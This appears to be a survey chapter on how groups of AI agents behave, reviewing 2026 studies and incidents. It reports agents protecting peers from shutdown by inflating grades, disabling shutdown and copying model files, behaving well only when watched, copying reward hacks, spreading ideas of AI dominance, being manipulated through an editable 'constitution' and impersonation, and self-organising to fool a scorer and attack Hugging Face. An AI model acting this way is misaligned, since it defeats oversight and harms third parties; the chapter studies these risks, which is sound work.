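Most of the experiments so far don't directly compare a group with one agent doing the same job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in twelve scenarios where the most profitable solution is also harmful.

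In ten scenarios, a client described a business problem to a consultancy, which wrote a proposal. Each problem came from a real case in which an American federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. The same model played all the consultancy's managers, specialists and interns, who worked together by email. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the same roles, and was told to simulate a discussion between them before writing.

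An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for ethics. It based the ethics score on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave, so that score measures whether a model keeps to its developer's standard when it works in a group.

In the other two scenarios, a project manager and several programmers wrote software, and the researchers measured what it did. One program had to recommend 50 news articles to maximise views, in a data set where false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

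The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

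In all three settings, organisations using Opus 4.1 did better business than single agents but behaved less ethically. The ethics gap was very wide in the consultancy, partly because single agents more often declined to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score and a low business score. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap shrank by 22%, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. The remaining gap is 1.59 standard deviations, which is still very large.

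The AI grader's scores may exaggerate this difference, however. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organisations. They also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the others. But the difference was 0.87 standard deviations, half the 1.74 from the AI grader's scores.

A group of agents can easily end up refusing requests less often than its members would alone. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses a request 40% of the time, and those that agree can finish the job without the rest. The group then refuses only when all five do, which happens about 1% of the time. Something similar happened in the consultancy, where agents that didn't object stopped emailing those that did and continued the work without them.

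Splitting up the work caused further problems. An agent with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but one that only had to produce financial projections rarely considered how the plan would affect people. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while organisations mostly left the safeguards out. Reviewers didn't correct this, because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, a programmer who had written a more balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

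These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself. The comparison also changes several things at once, because an organisation has more agents, narrower roles and more rounds of work than a single agent, even one that simulates a discussion. An agent that sees only the financial projections might ignore ethics just as readily without exchanging any messages. Running each role separately would show how much of the gap comes from narrow tasks and how much from interaction.

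Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies that varied in size (3 to 16 agents), hierarchy and connections between agents. The gap did not depend strongly on any of these.

The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis settings but stayed the same in the news setting, where both improved by about the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps. The two OpenAI models tested had no consistent gap, but for GPT-4.1 this was partly because even single agents scored low on ethics, and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Better training of individual models can therefore improve groups too, but a developer would have to test the group to know whether it has.

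### Cheating spreads through shared work

A group can also behave badly because one member's misconduct spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, he set programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents could pass that test only by writing code to fit it, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault instead.

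Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read it, 30 of 68 cheated.

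Seeing other agents' work had a much larger effect. In the team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table shows the effect of putting one accepted cheat in the record of past work.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
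| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents may take the record as a sign that cheating is allowed. A rejection removes most of that effect, but the record still contains a method that works.

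Warnings from honest agents were less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed acceptance. In another experiment with no acceptance label, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

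All 84 agents repeated the accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying may therefore require only an example of successful cheating, whether or not it comes from a teammate. A developer can put such an example in the record and test how a single agent responds, without running a whole team.

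The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record and 39% for fresh agents that took over with only written notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved a faulty test in a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of misconduct.

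### Ideas that agents pass on

A cheat spreads among agents because it helps them with their task. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether an idea unrelated to the task can also spread. They defined a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. Some of the ideas they used were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate humans.

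In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one of them had instructions to spread the idea. The researchers counted another agent as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmless ideas spread among nearly all the models tested. The belief in AI dominance spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Some converted Gemini agents dropped their work and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined, though the most harmful actions were rare. The idea usually failed to reach the rest of the team when it had to pass through one intermediary.

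In the second setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept only what they had saved in files from the conversation. This setup tests whether an idea can keep spreading without its source. An idea reaches a growing number of agents only if each agent that carries it converts more than one other on average. In experiments with ideas that called for a specific action, agents that had copied the idea into their core instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Two meetings each would be enough, since 2 × 0.55 is 1.1. Agents that had saved the idea elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would need six meetings each. Preventing agents from rewriting their own core instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably.

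The simplest and most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's core instructions. It gave the agent almost total immunity, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes also talked the other agent out of the idea. Agents were less susceptible, too, when they had a task to do or when the message seemed to come from social media. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the risk to be real but currently limited and fairly easy to mitigate.

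That conclusion may not hold for misconduct in general. Agents in Vaid's experiments already had an explicit rule against cheating, and many broke it once they had seen a cheat succeed. A warning about strange ideas from other agents may do little to stop them from copying a shortcut that looks like ordinary work. Papadopoulos and colleagues also designed their ideas to spread and tested them mainly on two fairly small models, so their experiments provide little evidence about which ideas might arise and spread naturally. Anderson suggests that the ideas might have spread weakly partly because such spread is hard to simulate realistically.

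### Influence without a visible message

Warnings and filters work only against influence that can be noticed. In *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), influence passed between agents through text that seemed unrelated to it. The method relies on accidental associations inside a model. For example, a model told to favour a certain number may also become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

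The researchers gave the first of six agents such a number and had each agent talk to the next in a chain. They discarded conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up less than 1% of the total. On average across ten numbers associated with the lion, the first agent then named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally did, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often. Conversations about random numbers had smaller effects.

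The influence clearly reached the end of the chain, but by then it was very small, despite these multiples. With the most effective number, the first agent's rate rose 1,386-fold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the normal rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent's average rate was therefore less than 0.25%, and even with the most effective number, which multiplied its rate by 9.4, it named the lion less than 1% of the time.

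Weckbecker and colleagues also found that such a bias in one agent can make others less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. This loss of accuracy is closer to a safety problem than a preference for lions is, and a filter that searches messages for harmful content would probably miss the bias. However, the models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The association between a number and an idea also differs from model to model, so a group of different models should be harder to influence this way than a group of copies.

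### Models that protect other models

Companies increasingly use one agent to check another's work, and that check fails if the first agent protects the second. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

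*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments set in a fictional AI company. An agent had to grade another model or manage the server that held that model's files, and documents in the agent's environment described their past interactions. If the agent did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Agents raised the other model's grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the model's files to another server. Some behaved properly only when they believed people were watching.

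In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's files in up to 97%. Agents protected even models that had been uncooperative, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it knew of another model (31% of trials) than when it didn't (1%).

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would end in a shutdown, called them unethical and sometimes tried to change the user's mind. An open refusal still obstructs the person in charge, but that person knows about it and can give the job to someone else. A secretly inflated grade is more dangerous because whoever relies on it has no reason to check it.

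Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or overgeneralizing a rule against causing harm, and the researchers did not rule out a real preference for preserving other models. The wording of a test can also affect the results. In earlier research, Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped trying to avoid their own shutdown when prompts did not stress the importance of reaching a goal. Song's prompts did not stress this either, so such wording can't directly explain her results. But her scenarios gave the agent a relationship with the other model and made that model's shutdown depend on the agent's work, and both could encourage role-play. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied model files when it ran in standard software for coding agents. That test used more realistic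 tools, but the situation was still staged.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding from each agent which model produced the work it is checking. This would help if agents mainly favour models they recognise, but it may not if they protect any AI system they believe to be in danger, as the results with uncooperative models suggest. A company could also hide the consequences of a bad grade. An agent has no reason to push a score above some threshold if it doesn't know that a lower score means shutdown.

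## Agents observed in the open: Moltbook and Agents of Chaos

In the peer-preservation tests, as in the other experiments described so far, researchers wrote the situations that the agents reacted to. No researcher set a task on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents where tens of thousands of them began exchanging messages in late January 2026. But people often intervened, and the public record rarely shows when, so it is hard to tell which norms the agents formed on their own.

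### How the agents ran

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote and start topic-based communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model of the owner's choice to memory, tools and messaging, so the site brought together agents built on different models. The owner's instructions included a file, SOUL.md, that described the agent's personality. A second file, SKILL.md, came from Moltbook and explained how to use the site. It also suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today".

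OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, called heartbeats. The instructions in Moltbook's file were to leave at least four hours between visits. On each visit, an agent read some posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant again. Its owner could also prompt it at any time and tell it exactly what to post.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but registrations meant little. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents (Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop",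 which matches the site's rules but not how people used it.

### A society counted by keywords

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, makes the strongest claims about an emerging society of agents. It covers 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments between 28 January and 5 February. It reports that these agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

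They found these institutions by searching for keywords, which turned up 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy. A keyword search can't distinguish a working institution from a joke about one. Crustafarianism, the best-known religion, had five tenets and a lobster god, but its community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers. The same method found 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones. The hostile posts got much more attention than this 21-to-1 ratio did.

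Zhang and colleagues call the sociability an illusion. Almost nine in ten comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and nearly half of all submolts went silent within an hour of their creation. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found that activity and popularity were distributed much as in human communities, with a few accounts far more active and popular than the rest. But such an uneven distribution can arise even if agents form no lasting relationships.

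More worryingly, attacks seemed to be popular. Posts that Zhang and colleagues flagged as attacks scored 309 points on average, compared with 51 for other posts. They classed the four highest-scoring posts on the site as social engineering, or manipulation through persuasion. Most of these urged agents to free themselves from human control.

The scores are poor evidence of what agents liked. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the study, and another post on the site included working code for exploiting a flaw in the vote count. Three of the four top posts also came from accounts that Li links to a bot farm. Those accounts and a fourth wrote 32% of all the comments Li had collected by 5 February, and they posted nearly all of theirs on that day. Based on Zhang and colleagues' averages, the four top posts received more than half of all the points given to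 attack posts.

The replies are more informative. Of the comments on attack posts, 17.0% discussed the ideas as philosophy, 7.5% warned about or reported the post, and 4.9% went along with it. But these figures describe only what agents wrote, and an agent that announced its liberation in a comment may have continued doing its owner's tasks as before.

### Copied templates and enforced norms

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for about a month and looked for norms. In each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, they grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. The model found such a pattern in at least one group in 130 of the submolts.

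Feng and colleagues call these patterns norms, but this test does not show that agents expected or enforced them. Posts may look alike simply because the agents that wrote them read the same instruction file, ran on the same model or had the same owner. For example, Li pointed out that the phrase "my human", which looked like a custom agents had developed for talking about their owners, appeared in Moltbook's SKILL.md. The patterns also aren't necessarily conventions like those in the naming game. Testing that would require changing what the other agents post and seeing whether the pattern changes too.

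Feng and colleagues checked their judge against a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, in which agents posted a fixed line of code to create or trade tokens. These posts made up 57% of the data. On 9 February, agents made 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Because a simple program can recognise the code, the researchers could confirm that the judge identified these groups almost perfectly. This success with a fixed template does not show that the judge can also recognise a norm.

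The flood of tokens also spilled into communities devoted to other subjects, where Feng and colleagues found something closer to enforcement. Agents complained about the flood in 305 of the 886 distinct posts that discussed it. One agent objected that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the token code. The scheme reached 47 communities unrelated to such trading. Agents complained in 21 of them, and also in 30 communities that the scheme had not reached.

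In these cases, agents did criticize others for breaking a shared expectation. But there were only 305 complaints, compared with roughly 600,000 token posts, and the study doesn't show whether anyone stopped posting because of a complaint. Scripts that never read replies probably produced many of the posts. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that had posted an identical token message 2,411 times under 136 names.

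Warnings about risky instructions would matter more for safety than complaints about spam. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained any word from a list that included "run", "use", "must" and "steps". By this measure, 18.4% of posts were instructions. They counted a comment as a warning, or "enforcement", if it used words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Warnings were more common under posts with instructions than under other posts, although endorsements outnumbered warnings overall.

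Manik and Wang plot this difference without stating its size, and their word lists make it hard to interpret. For example, "You must read this poem" would count as an instruction. A post about computer security will often contain words like "run" and attract replies containing "risky", even if everyone replying agrees with it. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction, so their data cannot show whether a warning prevented harm.

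### Posting times as a test of autonomy

If owners dictated the interesting posts, then even well-measured norms would be evidence about people. Li tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that runs on heartbeats should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

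CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap.

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 3.5 and 12 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could be classified, which left 82% of agents unclassified. Of those classified, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% in between. The autonomous group amounts to 1,510 agents, or less than 3% of all those that posted.

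Li then searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines and compared how common each was before and after a security shutdown that began on 31 January.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Fall in its share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
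| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li concluded that the stories about machine consciousness and rebellion were overwhelmingly the work of people.

The shutdown also served as a natural experiment, because Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login when it came back and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents under close human direction to return at a different time from those running by themselves. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as the main confirmation that the method works.

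### What the timing test can get wrong

An agent can run entirely by itself and still fail the test, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats between posts then follows a geometric distribution, which has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing one by the other gives

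CoV = √(1 − *p*).

The CoV is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though no person is involved. Posting on only some visits cannot by itself raise the CoV above 1, but bursts of activity can, for example if an agent posts more when the site is full of topics it was told to care about.

The shutdown itself could cause a bigger error. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 40 times after it, would have one long gap between posts. If that gap lasted 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, the agent's CoV would be 1.1. But the start and restart times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart, which would give a CoV of 1.6. Either way, the agent would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule.

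Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, the method would have tended to class any agent active before and after the shutdown as human-influenced. That would also undermine the natural experiment, because many of the agents that returned within six hours had presumably been active before the shutdown, and the gap would make them look irregular regardless of who was directing them.

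The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the restart. In one, human-run agents came back first because autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the other, the share of autonomous agents jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because they needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people returned. The shutdown was a weak test of the method if either order would have confirmed it.

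Timing could also mislead in the other direction, making human-directed posts look autonomous. An owner could write an advertisement and schedule it for every four hours, or write a prophet's personality into SOUL.md and never touch the agent again. Timing can at best show who triggered a post, and gives little evidence of who chose its subject. Li found no significant association between an agent's timing and signs of human direction in its posts, such as promotional language.

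The origins of the six themes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Li could classify the first poster for only four of them. Since 84.7% of all classified agents were not autonomous, four agents picked at random would all be non-autonomous about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). The first agent to use a keyword may also have had no connection to the post that later went viral. The themes' decline after the shutdown isn't specific evidence that people were behind them, because "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, declined more than consciousness or Crustafarianism.

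Even so, humans probably often directed the agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people exploited the site's weak security to stage some of its most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. Li's test was inconclusive on that theme. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they attribute to owners prompting their agents. But part of this pattern could arise because OpenClaw can run on its owner's computer, and an agent running on a laptop stops when someone closes it.

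A better test would need agents whose owners had agreed to have their prompts recorded. Without such data, the 15.3% and 54.8% figures are best read as describing how regularly the agents posted.

### What became of Moltbook

On 10 March, Meta announced that it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, who joined Meta's AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2026). Most of the studies above use data from January and February, months before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots. They therefore describe agents that enthusiasts set up, often to see what would happen, rather than the mass-market agents that now shop for millions of people.

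What the agents wrote could still affect later models if developers train on it. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on posts from the site's first 12 days. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 37% to 19% after the heaviest training. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score almost as much, to 21%. Brach and colleagues concluded that Moltbook's content was mostly harmless, low-quality text. But they also found that agents had posted passwords, access keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets on public pages, which directly harms the agents' owners.

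### Six agents and twenty researchers

A smaller project avoided much of the uncertainty about who was directing whom. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and published logs of their conversations with people and with one another. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with permanent storage and unrestricted access to the command line. The agents also had email accounts and could chat on Discord.

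Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. "Agents of Chaos" reports sixteen case studies, with eleven main cases and five that mostly record failed attacks. The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong, so they did not measure how often attacks worked or record every failed attempt. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

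People initiated most of the agents' actions in Agents of Chaos. The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled tasks to pursue a goal by themselves, and kept asking for instructions even when told to act autonomously. This makes it more plausible that people prompted much of what happened on Moltbook. But scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update on 10 February, the last day of Li's data. Faults like this could make a fully autonomous agent's timing look irregular.

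One case began when the owner of two agents, Ash and Flux, thought they were stuck in an endless conversation, panicked, and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even with full access to both agents, the owner had mistaken human direction for the agents' own behavior.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. One of them told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. The two agents continued for about an hour, designed a coordination procedure nobody had asked for, and then ended the exchange themselves. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in.

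### How one agent became a route to others

In the most serious case of agents influencing one another, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added invented holidays with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down, so it sent Flux manipulative emails. The researcher also added a list of banned members, which led Ash to remove people from the server.

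Ash refused about half the time at first. The researcher then reworded the rules, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, until it complied. Without being told to, Ash also sent Jarvis the link and explained the document.

The case shows how an attacker's instructions could reach a second agent, but not that Jarvis obeyed them. The "mind viruses" Papadopoulos and colleagues tested travelled as text the receiving agent could read and reject. A link is harder to defend against, because an agent could inspect the constitution, find nothing wrong and save the link, and the attacker could change the rules the next day.

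False information about people can spread the same way. In a later case, on 19 February, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a named man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, which failed only because the site had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

The agents also shared useful knowledge through the same channels. Doug had learned to download research papers, and when a person prompted it, it taught Mira to do the same. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it, but after some trial and error the two agents found an address that worked.

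### Warnings between agents

The best example of protection also involved Doug and Mira. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, which shows that agents running on the same model don't always make the same choice. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed the matching requests and warned Mira that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". Mira asked their owner for guidance and said it would stop complying with such requests.

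No one had told Doug to look for attacks on Mira, and an agent working alone could not have seen that the request was part of a pattern. But the new policy may not have lasted. Shapira and colleagues found no record of it in Mira's memory files, so Mira might well have complied again in a later conversation.

Agreement between the two agents was less useful in another case. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email as a trick, and one praised their "good redundancy". But each had checked the story by asking the owner through the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over. If the email had been true, the impostor would have answered, and both agents would have believed him.

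Ash also received something like a punishment from an agent outside the laboratory. A researcher had told Ash a secret password and then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email program, and the next day it described the episode on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. Unlike the complaints about token spam, the list named an offender, which is a step towards a sanction. But the charge was wrong, since the researcher had volunteered the password. Ash had no way to appeal, and the listing would harm it only if other agents checked the list before dealing with it.

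## What investigators found when OpenAI's agents organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and organised themselves without anyone prompting them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents of Chaos, by comparison, involved six agents, and people prompted most of what they did.

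Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own findings, and a technical report gives more detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its private reasoning, which the studies of Moltbook lacked.

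### Isolated agents with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to exploit one specified flaw in one program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

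Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

All the agents installed software through one shared server, where some noticed traces of the others. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the server to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

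This agent had not heard of any earlier board, but other agents had started one on the same server about five hours before. Agents had also been leaving one another notes during training since May, and OpenAI had erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the server on 6 July. Agents came up with the idea more than once, so it can't be due to one unusual agent.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check.

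More than a thousand agents were no better than one at noticing this mistake. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not report whether it had passed. New agents read on the board that the scorer was strict, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

### How a coordinator arose

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. It had a much larger computing budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes, reasoning that it "can take over research". The newcomer saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board, divided the search for a way to fool the scorer into three main approaches, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

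Agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment traceable to the coordinator. This looks much like an orchestrator with subagents, except that nobody had appointed the orchestrator and each agent acting as a subagent already had a task from OpenAI.

However, the coordinator had limited authority. It sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5%, and other agents had taken over much of the coordination, including the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The other agents lacked the coordinator's time and this agent's access.

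### Conventions that agents copied

On Moltbook, researchers could rarely tell whether agents had copied a custom from each other or had all learned it from the same instructions. The OpenAI transcripts sometimes show which happened. As the board filled up, its list of messages became too long to read easily. On 9 July one agent created a separate mailbox for itself and announced it, but no one used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first.

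The second agent then tried to write to a teammate's mailbox, which did not exist because the convention was only minutes old. By 11 July both agents were using their own mailboxes. Another agent looked at a seven-minute-old mailbox, reasoned that the convention would give it a shorter list to read, and made its own. The mailbox was therefore invented independently and then spread by copying.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

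Hundreds of agents were using the same files and accounts, so they needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. They called the agent in charge of a file or line of work its owner. Agents used HOLD to ask for a pause, VETO to block a proposed action, STOP to call for an action to end, and GO to give permission. About 3,800 messages dealt with this kind of coordination, including assignments and plans. That was roughly 5% of the messages investigators could classify, excluding files.

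In one case the system worked well. A file that several agents depended on disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was allowed to write there. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it reasoned. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

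Agents could also use a veto to enforce an ethical limit. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted data set from an account it had no right to use. It asked on the board for consent or a veto, and it obeyed when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The veto came from the same agent name that had posted the Hugging Face login credentials used in the attack, so this agent objected to deceiving a person even though it had helped break into a company.

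The norms failed in several ways:

- An agent proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, and it went ahead.
- Some agents ignored requests to pause. One complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that the other group "ignored our pause requests".
- An agent found that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD, so a job it had planned would now run the wrong code.
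- Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody had intended.

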